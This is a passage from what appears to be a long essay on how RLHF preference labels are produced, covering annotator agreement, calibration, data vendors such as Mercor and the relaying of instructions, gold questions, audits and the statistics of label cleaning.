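Only the shared understanding would help with new comparisons, but all three would raise agreement on the old ones. Agreement can reach 100% with no gain in accuracy. Suppose two researchers settled every dispute by tossing a coin and both recorded the result. They would agree on every pair, but under the assumptions above each would still be right 84% of the time, since the toss would give the right answer in half of the disputes.

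Showing labelers the expected answers can produce a jump of similar size. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, 12 trainee labelers each classified 34 messages in three ways. On average, they agreed with the reference labels 65.4% of the time. After they saw the reference labels and revised their answers, agreement rose to 92.3% and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The paper warns against treating the second set of figures as a measure of independent reliability. Those figures show that labelers were willing to change their answers when they saw the expected ones.

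Gains from calibration look smaller when labelers judge alone afterward. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two labelers answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 episodes of an AI agent's work. On one question, they agreed on only 65% of the episodes. After recalibrating, they independently answered that question again for all 120 and agreed on 74%, or 11 more episodes, though some of the improvement may have come from remembering the episodes. Kappa was still only 0.31, partly because both labelers answered yes at least 69% of the time. They still disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes, and they settled these disagreements by reviewing the evidence together at a meeting. The final data has one set of labels for each episode and doesn't show that about half of the episodes needed a meeting.

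A better test of calibration would use new items. *RuleSafe-VL* partly does this by leaving the items that labelers discussed during calibration out of its agreement figures. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers could have discussed 50 comparisons and then judged 50 others alone. If they still agreed 90% of the time, memory could not be the reason, though the agreement would still be evidence of reliability rather than validity.

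### When discussion makes people more accurate

Researchers need a task with right answers to find out whether discussion improves accuracy. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers two such tasks. One was to decide whether a sentence implied a person had lived in a particular place, following rules stricter than common sense. Under these rules, a national official lives in her country, but a city official doesn't necessarily live in her city.

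Workers first passed a training quiz and answered all the questions alone. The system then paired people who had given different answers and let them argue in a chat window. Nobody had to agree, and either person could end the conversation. The average worker's accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points. In a comparison group, workers saw a written argument for the other answer and could reconsider, but could not reply. Their accuracy rose by 6.8 points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.014), although the comparison group had only 12 people.

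The other task was a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, based on the board game Codenames. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% among 12 workers, but there was no comparison group. The researchers had chosen puzzles for which experts agreed on a single best answer, and they paid a bonus to workers who held the right answer at the end of a discussion. These conditions are very favorable for argument, because the person who is right can usually show why.

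Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to see why workers had changed their answers. On the question of where people lived, workers made 79% of their changes because a partner's argument convinced them, and 18% because they learned something about the rules. In 16% of the discussions that reached the right answer on this task, somebody reused reasoning from an earlier discussion. A labeler who repeats the researcher's remark about "unusual risk" to a new colleague passes on a ruling in the same way. The ruling can then spread without anyone adding it to the guidelines, and may change a little each time it is repeated.

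Discussion improved the answers that people had discussed, but Chen and colleagues found no significant gain on questions that workers later answered alone, even though many workers in the pilot experiments had reported understanding the task much better after talking. With so few workers, the experiment could have missed a modest amount of learning. This is a serious limitation for RLHF, because a team that discusses 30 pairs on a call may label several thousand others alone. Discussing them all would take too long, since each discussion in the study took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering.

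The ibuprofen pair raises both kinds of question. If a labeler chose A because she believed the two drugs are dangerous together, a colleague could correct her, and her labels would become more accurate. But how much caution a machine should show to a healthy adult is not a factual question. Discussing it can lead ten people to agree without making their view any more correct, and the labeler who argues best may have the most influence. A developer that wanted to learn what people prefer would lose part of its data that way.

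### What labelers believe about the model

A conversation can change labels without anyone stating a rule. If a researcher mentions on a weekly call that the model often gets drug doses wrong, a labeler could reasonably start to prefer responses that send the user to a pharmacist.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied this effect with a simulated self-driving car. They use a formula like the one for reward models, except that each score depends on what the labeler believes about the machine:

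P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α × (v(A) − v(B)))

Here v(A) is how good the labeler thinks the actions in A are, given how well she expects the machine to perform after training, and α is how consistently she follows that opinion. Whether a short road along a cliff is a good choice depends on the driver's skill. Two labelers who both want a quick trip with no crash can choose different roads because they disagree about how well the car will drive after training.

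In the experiment, participants compared 15 pairs of videos. The car drove legally in every video, but in each pair it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group had watched neither. Nobody told participants how capable the car was, but the comments they wrote just after this first video suggest that those who saw the crash thought less of its abilities.

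The group that had seen the crash gave more cautious preferences than the group that had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The researchers describe the effect as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore shows that opposite impressions can make people's preferences differ, but not that either video on its own would change what labelers normally do.

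The result also depends on heavy filtering. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group. It counted only answers with extreme reported confidence. The researchers did this to exclude people who were rushing, but unsure participants might have reacted differently. Judging a car is also quite unlike judging text, where the labeler can often see everything that matters on the page.

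Dandekar and colleagues argue that a labeler should take the machine's weaknesses into account, because training may not produce a machine good enough for the risky option. They tested this with simulated labelers and a program that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. When the program moved at random half the time, labels that allowed for the random moves led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect play. But accurate beliefs did not always help. When only a tenth of the moves were random, labels that assumed perfect play led to a score of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for labels based on the true rate.

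They advise showing labelers a representative sample of what the current model does, rather than a selection that steers them toward the preferences a developer wants. This distinction is hard to maintain in informal conversation. A researcher who describes the model's worst mistake of the week is probably not trying to manipulate labelers, but is still giving them an unrepresentative example.

Remarks like this probably matter most when labelers have no firm opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on context, and some reflect no preference. A story about drug doses is unlikely to change the mind of a labeler who has always hated disclaimers, but it might lead one who can barely tell two responses apart to choose the safer one for the rest of the week. A developer could test for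 this effect by comparing the labels of people who were on the call with those of people who missed it, using pairs that nobody had discussed.

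## The data vendor between researcher and labeler

OpenAI hired labelers through vendors, but its researchers still talked to the labelers in chat rooms and on video calls. Other developers have no direct contact with their labelers, and every instruction, question and answer goes through the vendor's staff. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as common with outside annotation services. Job titles vary, but there are often at least two people in between: a project lead who deals with the developer, and a team lead or reviewer who deals with the labelers.

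### One instruction and one question

Suppose the researcher who ruled on the ibuprofen pair can't speak to her labelers. She sends the vendor's project lead three sentences. Labelers should prefer the short answer to a medical question unless the user shows signs of unusual risk. One specific warning is fine. She wants to get rid of the disclaimer at the top.

The project lead has eight teams to brief and shortens this to "The client wants less hedging in medical answers." The summary is accurate but leaves out the exception for users at risk. One of the team leads needs something his reviewers can check quickly, so he tells them to look for the shorter response. A labeler then picks an answer that opens with "yes" and adds one line about ulcers. This is just what the researcher wanted, but a reviewer sends it back as a mistake. The labeler never saw the original three sentences, so she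 has no reason to think the reviewer is wrong.

A few days later, the labeler gets a pair of responses to a father who asks whether his nine-year-old can take both drugs. She asks the team lead whether shorter is still better when the patient is a child. If he answers, he has made a ruling that the researcher doesn't know about. If he passes the question on, the project lead adds it to a list of thirty others for the weekly call and summarizes it there as "Some people are unsure how short medical answers should be." The researcher replies that they should be as short as is safe. She never learns that anyone asked about a child, so she doesn't add guidance about children to the guidelines.

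Losses like these compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who passes on a message keeps a particular detail 80% of the time. The detail then survives three handoffs with probability 0.8³, or 51%. A question that goes up the chain and returns as an answer takes six handoffs, which lowers the probability to 0.8⁶, or 26%. The vendor can avoid these losses for the written guidelines by giving every labeler the same document, so the chain matters most for what the guidelines leave out.

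An intermediary can also make instructions clearer. A project lead who has run ten similar projects may know that labelers will read "hedging" as "length," and ask the researcher for examples before briefing anyone. The middlemen in Collins's laser study failed to pass on the technique, but they had never built the laser. A project lead who had labeled a hundred pairs himself and gone through his mistakes with the researcher would be better able to pass on the researcher's judgment.

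### Pods and their leads

The vendor micro1 has published an account of how it runs RLHF work, and believes other companies use the same concepts under different names. It defines a project as work that follows one set of instructions and goes to labelers with the same specialization. Labelers must pass the project's benchmark tasks before they start on production tasks. If the instructions change significantly, micro1 thinks it is usually best to start a new project.

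The company groups its staff into pods, typically of ten labelers, five reviewers and one lead. The lead answers questions, gives guidance and upholds quality standards. Leads are often senior reviewers or members of the client team. A lead from the client team may hear directly from the developer what it wants. A lead who is a senior reviewer probably knows the labeling better but may learn what the developer wants through a colleague.

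Micro1's platform keeps a record of every stage of a task. When a reviewer sends work back, the earlier version stays on record, and the system can return the task to the labeler who did it. A developer with access to these records could notice that reviewers in one pod keep rejecting longer medical answers. But it could not tell why unless the reviewers had written down their reasons, because the records don't include what a lead tells a labeler in conversation.

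At this ratio, a project with 1,000 labelers would need 100 pods, and a ruling would pass through 100 leads, who might each explain it a little differently. The reviewers in a pod learn from the same lead as the labelers they check, so they are unlikely to notice if the lead has misunderstood a ruling. Measuring agreement only within pods would miss the mistake too. If the vendor instead gives the same items to labelers picked at random from the whole project, nearly all the comparisons will be between pods, since only nine of a labeler's 999 colleagues are in her pod.

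Researchers can consult outside labelers before deciding what the labelers will judge. In *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged long conversations that mixed text and images. The researchers, from Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, first held several rounds of in-depth discussion with their annotation team about existing datasets and earlier work, then settled on nine things to judge. Four concerned single turns, such as whether an image matched the text beside it, and five concerned whole conversations, such as whether the model had kept track of the context.

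Professional reviewers checked the crowdworkers' labels against the guidelines. The labels came with short written explanations of the scores, as well as criticisms and suggested improvements. Explanations are useful when many people stand between the labeler and the researcher. A reviewer who sees only that a labeler chose the longer answer can't tell whether the labeler misread the question or disagrees about how much caution is right. If the labeler has written "the patient is a child," the reviewer may realize that the instruction itself needs changing.

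### Direct and relayed feedback at IBM

The best comparison of direct and relayed feedback comes from Rosenthal and colleagues' study at IBM, which ran from May 2024 to May 2025. Two groups of people wrote conversations to test chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they base their answers on passages retrieved from a collection of documents. In each turn, a writer asked a question, marked which of the retrieved passages were relevant, searched for better ones, and corrected the chatbot's answer to fit them. The researchers wanted conversations that were hard for a chatbot, so they counted more corrected answers and a wider range of passages as signs of quality.

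Seven of the writers worked for IBM and could message or call the researchers for an immediate answer. The other 40 came from a professional annotation company, and the researchers could not contact them. Instead, the researchers met the company's representative every week and sent feedback and answers to questions in batches. The representative chose how to pass these on.

After a small pilot, both groups were told that their questions were too easy. The researchers improved the training slides, added examples of how to make a conversation harder, and built reminders and a final checklist into the software. The internal writers also had video meetings and a second small pilot, and received some of their feedback while they worked.

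| Average per conversation | Pilot, internal | Pilot, external | Main task, internal | Main task, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Turns with an edited answer | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Unique relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Share of turns edited | 41% | 28% | 92% | 71% |
| Unique passages per turn | 1.08 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 1.74 |

The last two rows divide the averages above them by the number of turns, which makes the gap look much smaller. In the main task, internal conversations had 2.3 times as many edited turns as external ones, but they were also 1.8 times as long. The external writers also improved. Their share of edited turns rose from 28% to 71%, so much of the researchers' criticism reached them, through either the representative or the new software.

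The main-task figures cover 127 conversations by internal writers and 491 by external writers. The external writers had produced 800, but the annotation company's reviewers rejected 309. The internal writers then reviewed a large sample from both groups, editing conversations where they could and rejecting the rest. They kept 110 of the 127 internal conversations (87%) and 173 of 251 external ones (69%). They also kept 53 of 75 that a language model had generated (71%), though these drew on a much narrower range of passages.

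The company had already approved all 251 external conversations, and IBM's reviewers rejected nearly a third of them. If those 251 were typical of the conversations the company approved, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both reviews. The company's reviewers may have been more lenient than IBM's. They may also have misunderstood what IBM wanted, since they presumably heard about it from the same representative as the writers did.

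IBM's reviewers may have preferred their own group's work, as Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers point out that software had flagged 74% of the rejected external conversations for problems such as too few edits, but it had also flagged 60% of the accepted ones. They say reviewers were able to repair many of those. That is plausible, but the flags are still weak evidence that the reviewers were impartial.

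A February 2025 survey, answered by all seven internal writers and 24 of the external ones, gives a better idea of what the external writers had missed. The researchers wanted writers to sort out the passages before editing the answer, because the answer has to fit the passages. Every internal writer described that order. Some external writers didn't, including three of the ten who had written more than 100 conversations. Practice doesn't correct a misunderstanding if nobody who knows better is watching. Some of the writers who got the order wrong also rated their own understanding of the technology highly.

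The researchers also learned less from the external group and received no feedback from it on the quality of the tutorials. Internal writers had already raised many of the problems in the external group's early conversations directly with the researchers, who used those comments to improve the videos and guidelines for everyone else.

Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that reminders in the software can partly replace the feedback researchers would otherwise give in person. Their survey provides only limited support for this. Writers rated from 1 to 5 how much the quality of conversations would fall without the reminders. The external writers had the least contact with the researchers, yet they valued the reminders less, with an average of 2.9 compared with 4.3 for the internal writers.

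The groups differed in several ways besides direct contact. IBM paid internal writers by the hour and external writers a fee for each accepted conversation. If that fee was flat, external writers had good reason to stop at the minimum length, which could explain most of the difference in the number of turns. Five of the seven internal writers had done annotation for at least five years, compared with four of the 24 external writers who answered the survey. The internal writers also had more practice on this task. They wrote about 1,500 conversations over the year, or about 214 each, while the external group wrote about 5,000, or 125 each. Researchers can also give personal attention more easily to seven people than to 40, even if they can contact all of them.

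The study also had people write conversations rather than choose between responses, so it is only indirect evidence about RLHF. A writer's misunderstanding may leave visible signs, such as an unedited answer, but a labeler who picks the longer response for the wrong reason records the same A or B as one who picks it for the right reason. Misunderstandings could therefore be just as common in ranking and harder to find. On the other hand, choosing between two short answers has fewer steps to get wrong. A fairer test would take labelers from one vendor, pay them all the same way, and randomly assign half to a chat room with the researchers and half to a team lead who relays messages.

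### Joining a project in 2025 and 2026

IBM's external writers had a representative who met the researchers every week, but some workers at large vendors describe having far less guidance. The most detailed account is *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Much of it concerns Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that supplies AI developers with specialists such as lawyers, doctors and screenwriters. About 30,000 people work on Mercor's platform each week.

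The first stage is usually an interview with an AI system. A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya spoke on camera to an AI interviewer named Melvin, which asked specific questions that seemed to be based on her résumé. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how an AI interviewed Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. When Kozak talked about a family she had helped, the AI asked for more about the parent, much as her supervisors used to. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor tailors these interviews to the applicant's field.

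An interview like this can test whether someone knows social work, but not whether they agree with a particular developer. OpenAI tested for agreement when it screened labelers for InstructGPT, by comparing candidates' answers with its researchers' own. Here that test has to come later, in something like micro1's benchmark tasks. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the AI interviewers also use cadence, enunciation and pacing to measure how logically a candidate thinks. If so, vendors may be turning away good labelers because of how they speak.

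Onboarding can start very soon after the interview. For one project, Katya was to evaluate conversations between chatbots and real users on criteria such as how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. The offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, and the onboarding Zoom call was to start 45 minutes after she signed the contract. A worker whom Bianet calls Victoria described her onboarding at another project as steep, isolating and lacking in human guidance, though she eventually got used to the platform.

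Many users in the conversations Katya judged seemed to be practicing their English from Malaysia and Vietnam. Suppose one of them writes, "I very like cook, how I make pho?" One response gives a recipe, and the other corrects the sentence first. The second is probably better if the developer is building an English tutor, and the first if it is building a general assistant. On Katya's first project, managers called the developer only "the client" and did not tell her what the work was for. A labeler who knows this little has to guess which response the developer would want, and two sensible people could easily guess differently.

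The teams can be large and cut off from one another. Kozak's team had 40 contractors on a project of hundreds of people. Her team wrote instructions for a model to carry out social work tasks, a second team reviewed the model's answers, and a third filled in further information. Katya's first project had hundreds of people in one Slack channel. Another worker, Lindsay, found about 5,000 people on a project to tag Instagram videos for Meta.

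Mercor later ended Lindsay's project and invited thousands of its workers to do the same job at lower pay. The new Slack had no team leads and no help or support channels, and workers could no longer send each other direct messages. When they asked in the main channel whether they had to repeat assessments they had already passed, nobody there could tell them. Workers unsure how to apply an ambiguous guideline would have had just as much trouble getting an answer.

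Having a manager to ask doesn't always help either. Chris, who used to draft episodes for an unscripted television show, told Dzieza that requests for guidance could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." That answer is reasonable for some tasks. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* points out that developers hire people to do effectively editorial work, such as judging whether text is clear and accurate. In Coyne's terms, those labels are evidence, and a developer that wants a journalist's opinion should not tell her what to think. But Chris believed he would lose the job if he used his judgment and got it wrong. A worker in that position has to guess someone else's standard.

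Time limits can discourage people from reading even the guidance they have. Mercor used software to track Chris's working time to the second. He worried so much about exceeding the time target that he switched the software off while reading the instructions, which meant he read them unpaid.

Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project-based contract work can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something closer to a full-time job. She addressed the complaints about job security better than those about guidance. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said that many of the company's experts feel responsible for putting their knowledge into the models. She also said the tracking software makes sure that people work during billable hours and don't use AI to do the job,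 as some had done.

More than 30 interviews can't show how common poor onboarding is among 30,000 workers, especially since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Workers who joined Mercor earlier in its expansion told Dzieza that the company treated them well and that they could take questions to human supervisors. Still, the interviews show that a developer can't assume its labelers have someone to ask.

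### Why nobody names the client

Mercor contractors who learn a client's identity are not allowed to reveal it, even to colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in very general terms, such as their field of expertise. Dzieza found workers so afraid of breaking these rules that in public forums they invented new code names to refer to the existing ones.

Developers have good reason to want secrecy, because labeling instructions can reveal what a company thinks its model does badly and how it wants the model to behave. Some also use the same vendor as their competitors. Mercor's customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

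Competing developers have reason to share a data vendor. A developer that finds its model weak at chemistry might need chemists for only a few weeks, until it has enough data to see whether the model improves. The vendor can then offer the same chemists to another developer, and neither developer has to recruit and vet them. A vendor with only one customer would have long periods with no work for the chemists. But a shared vendor's staff may know what several competitors are working on, so each customer needs the vendor to keep its projects separate.

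Developers seem less comfortable when a rival owns part of the vendor. In 2025, Meta paid about $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Some of Scale's biggest customers, including OpenAI and Google, then phased out their work with it, according to reports cited by Claims Journal (2025). OpenAI turned to Mercor for more of its specialized data.

Secrecy affects the vendors' employees too. A senior employee of a major data company told Dzieza that its customers "want to keep us in the dark," so the company inevitably does the same to its contractors. Some developers aren't sure exactly what data they need. A team lead who replies "use your judgment" may therefore have no further guidance to give.

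In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling, in federal court in San Francisco. Scale alleges that while Ling was in contact with Mercor, he downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive, many of them about one large customer that Scale doesn't name in the complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) lists customer strategy documents among them. Scale also accuses Ling of contacting the customer on Mercor's behalf before he left Scale.

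Mercor co-founder Surya Midha told Axios that the company had no interest in Scale's trade secrets, had never opened Ling's files, and had offered to have Ling destroy them (*Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025). Scale objected that this would destroy evidence. The allegations concern business strategy and don't establish that anyone took a client's labeling instructions. But the dispute shows that vendors consider what they know about a customer valuable enough to sue over, and some of that knowledge leaves with the employee who managed the account.

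In 2026, attackers breached Mercor through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source program. Mercor confirmed the breach, and Meta paused its work with the company. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the stolen data may have included developers' training methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

Nobody has confirmed that the attackers obtained any developer's labeling instructions. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, TechCrunch examined a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which included material referring to Slack data and videos that appeared to show workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. Futurism inferred from the sample that the theft very likely exposed clients' information. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over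 the breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The company said it strongly disputed the lawsuits' "speculative claims" and was investigating with outside experts.

A vendor's Slack archive could contain hundreds of rulings, along with the questions that prompted them. A competitor might learn more about a developer's standard from the archive than from the guidelines. The archive would also be very useful to the developer, which may never have seen it. But attackers could steal it, so the vendor has a reason to delete old conversations when a project ends. Developers could ask for a copy of the rulings first, with the workers' names removed.

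## Checking labels: gold questions, review and pay

A developer that rarely speaks to its labelers has to look for misunderstandings in the labels themselves. It can mix in questions whose answers it has already decided, give the same item to several people, have a second person review the work, or audit a sample. The developer uses the results to decide which labels to keep, who stays on the project and sometimes who gets paid. Most of these checks compare a label with somebody else's answer, so they flag labels that differ from that answer even when it is a poor one.

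### What a gold question tests

On the data vendor Appen's platform, the customer who sets up a job writes the gold questions and sets the correct answers. Labelers answer some of these questions in an entrance quiz and others as they work. Each wrong answer lowers a labeler's accuracy score. If the score falls below the job's minimum, the system removes her, discards all her answers and replaces them with answers from a higher-scoring labeler. A few dozen gold answers can therefore determine whether hundreds of other labels are kept.

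Suppose a researcher makes the ibuprofen pair a gold question, with the one-line yes as the answer. A labeler who picks the hedged response is told only that the researcher wanted the other one. She might conclude that short medical answers are better, that disclaimers are bad, or that healthy adults don't need warnings. With any of these rules, she would get similar gold questions right. Then a pregnant user asks about ibuprofen. One response says only that it's better not to take it, and the other explains why and names a safer painkiller. A labeler who has learned "short is better" picks the first, while one who has learned "healthy adults don't need warnings" can pick the second, even though their gold scores are identical.

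Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* describes gold questions as both training and a test, and advises authors to write very clear reasons for each answer. This advice helps if the author knows her reasons and writes down all of them. For the ibuprofen pair, the reason "B is more concise" would be true but would teach labelers the wrong lesson.

Gold answers can also be wrong. If too many labelers miss and contest them, Appen pauses the job and emails the customer. If the customer still believes the answers are right, Appen suggests updating the instructions or giving clearer examples. This process should catch a gold answer that nearly everyone rejects, but it is less likely to catch one that 30% of labelers reject, and those labelers get lower scores.

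*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) argues that task instructions impose the customer's worldview on the data, and gold questions can do the same. Coyne would not always count this as a fault, because he associates gold labels written by a model's designers with extension, in which labelers reproduce the designers' judgment. The objection is much stronger when a developer wants to know what labelers themselves think.

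### How many labels it takes to spot carelessness

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how many labels an expert must check to tell a careful labeler from a careless one. In their model, a labeler properly considers a fraction η of the items and tosses a coin for the rest. People can differ even when they are careful, so let p be the probability that a careful labeler prefers response A, and p_e the probability that the expert does. Then:

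P(labeler and expert agree) = (1 + c̄η) / 2

Here c̄ is the average of c = 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½) over all items. If everyone always prefers the same response, c̄ is 1 and a fully careful labeler always matches the expert. If opinion on every item is evenly split, c̄ is 0 and a labeler matches the expert half the time, however careful she is.

For a small example, take one labeler who considers every item (η = 1) and another who considers only half of them (η = 0.5). Assume that p and p_e are equal. On items where 80% of people prefer the same response, c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. The careful labeler agrees with the expert (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 68% of the time, and the careless one (1 + 0.18) / 2 = 59%. Call these rates a and b. To keep the chance of failing the careful labeler and the chance of passing the careless one at about 5% each, the number of checked items has to be roughly:

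n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

| Share of people preferring the same response | Careful labeler agrees | Careless labeler agrees | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 75% | 11 |
| 95% | 91% | 70% | about 40 |
| 80% | 68% | 59% | about 300 |
| 60% | 52% | 51% | about 27,000 |

(The formula doesn't suit the top row, where the careful labeler never misses. The careless one gets 11 in a row with probability 0.75¹¹, or 4%.)

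Real preference data is often closer to the lower rows. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that for any test, the two error rates must add up to at least ½e^(−nD), where D measures how different the two labelers' data would look. On close pairs D is nearly zero, so n has to be large. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test that accounts for how divided people are on each item needed 100 to 500 checked labels to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because one response was usually clearly better. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred of them every week, and the company could hire the expert to do the labeling instead.

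A careful labeler who disagrees with the expert fares even worse under the formula. Suppose she prefers the hedged answer 90% of the time and the expert prefers the short one 90% of the time. Then c is −0.64, and she agrees with the expert on only 18% of such pairs, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. Working more carefully would lower her agreement on these pairs further.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose comparing each labeler with herself instead, by repeating some items. If a careful labeler changes her answer with probability δ/2, then:

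P(same answer twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.2, the careful labeler in the example repeats her answer 90% of the time and the careless one 70%, so about 40 repeated items would be enough to tell them apart. In the model this works even on items that divide people evenly, but people may well be less consistent on close items than on clear ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. It suggests using repeated items to find content people have no stable opinion about. Repetition also can't catch a labeler who always picks the longer response without reading either, because her answers will be perfectly consistent.

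A gold set needs far fewer items because its author can choose them from the top of the table. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends between a few tens and a hundred questions, with certain answers and the same format as ordinary items. The paper uses a reward model to select candidates, taking the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs where the model was most certain, its prediction matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of six datasets.

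In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, some gold questions were real comparisons and others were instructions to select a particular option. People who got every gold question right were more accurate on the ordinary items than people who missed at least one, and the gap was larger with the real comparisons. Labelers can easily spot an instruction to select an option, so following it is weak evidence of how they treat the other items.

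This is a good way to find people who aren't reading, but, like an entrance test made up of settled questions, it is a poor way to find people who apply a different standard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labeling on subjective tasks, used four test questions drawn from items with very high agreement. Labelers could answer all four correctly and still differ on everything difficult. Two of the labeling managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that gold labels will systematically miss problems if they don't represent the concept being measured. A developer could include the ibuprofen pair to test for its own standard, but it should then treat a miss as a reason to talk to the labeler, since a miss on that pair is hardly evidence of carelessness.

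### Overlap, review and audits

When several labelers judge the same item, the developer can measure how often they agree. If they split, the developer can take the majority answer, ask for a ruling or drop the item. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which collected preferences to test reward models, dropped 15% of its samples because labelers could not reach a consensus. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models ignore a user's stored preferences when they should, kept only items on which three labelers were unanimous. It excluded, for example, an unusual formatting style that some labelers found readable and others thought wrong for formal writing.

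Dropping disputed cases is sensible in a test, where a model's score should not depend on a disputed answer. But if they are dropped from training data, the reward model learns less about borderline questions, which users will still ask. Comparing overlapping labels also misses any mistake that all the labelers share.

In second-person review, a reviewer looks at one finished label and approves it, changes it or sends it back. This catches slips, such as overlooking the word "not" in the prompt, but misses errors that come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares. The reviewer also usually sees the label before forming an opinion, and may approve a choice she would not have made herself. Asking her to label the item without seeing the first answer avoids this, but takes longer.

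Researchers can audit a sample themselves. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), whose labelers judged videos, the team inspected 20% of every batch. If more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, a different labeler redid the entire batch. Suppose a batch has 100 labels, of which 15 are wrong. The team inspects 20 and rejects the batch if it finds at least three errors. The batch still has a 38% chance of passing, because the sample may contain two or fewer errors. This is less likely with larger batches, because the 20% sample is larger too.

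The result depends even more on what the auditor counts as an error. The *MultiWorldBench* inspectors checked whether a label followed the instructions and whether the video supported it. An audit like that would pass either answer to the ibuprofen pair, since both are defensible under the guideline "prefer the more helpful response." An auditor could instead count every label she disagrees with as an error. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, if one of them had labeled a batch and another had audited 20 of the labels this way, the batch would have failed about 94% of the time.

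### Disagreement that is worth keeping

Stiennon and colleagues' results show that cleaning up labels is not always worthwhile. Voting among three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team seldom used it because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs. Leaving out labels that labelers had marked as low-confidence made the reward model less accurate, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones. Leaving out labelers who agreed less with others did not help either.

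So an unreliable label can still be useful. A labeler who agrees with the researchers on 65% of hard pairs is often wrong, but across thousands of pairs she still picks the better response more often than not. The reward model learns from all her choices together, so some of the errors cancel out. Dropping her labels removes useful information along with the noise. The finding comes from one project with screened labelers, and it doesn't show that a developer should keep labels from people who choose at random.

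Cleaning labels can also change what the reward model learns. If labelers prefer the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, the reward model learns to score the shorter one 0.85 higher. If the developer uses the majority of three independent labels, the shorter answer is preferred 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time, and the gap in scores grows to 1.29. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the shorter answer is preferred in 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93% of those that remain, and the gap grows to 2.54, three times the original.

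If the 30% were slips, the larger gap is closer to what labelers really think, but if they came from people who wanted more caution, the developer has turned a moderate preference into a strong one. Coyne makes a similar distinction. When labelers stand in for the designers, disagreement can be treated as noise and a single yes-or-no answer is often enough. But a developer that wants to learn a community's standards should train on the percentage, because it needs to know how opinion is divided.

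### Finding the cause before choosing a remedy

A failed check shows that two answers differ but not why. Harvey and colleagues' five sources of bad labels are most useful here, because different sources need different remedies. The examples below are invented.

| Source | How it could affect the ibuprofen pair | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The labeler clicks on the wrong response | Give feedback, retrain or remove the labeler |
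| Ambiguity | "Helpful" could mean brief or thorough | Improve the instructions or the answer options |
| Impossibility | Nobody can tell whether the user has an ulcer | Reprocess the data or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Labelers want different amounts of caution from a machine | Improve the instructions or the answer options |
| Identity | The labeler submits a chatbot's choice as her own | Remove labelers outside the intended group |

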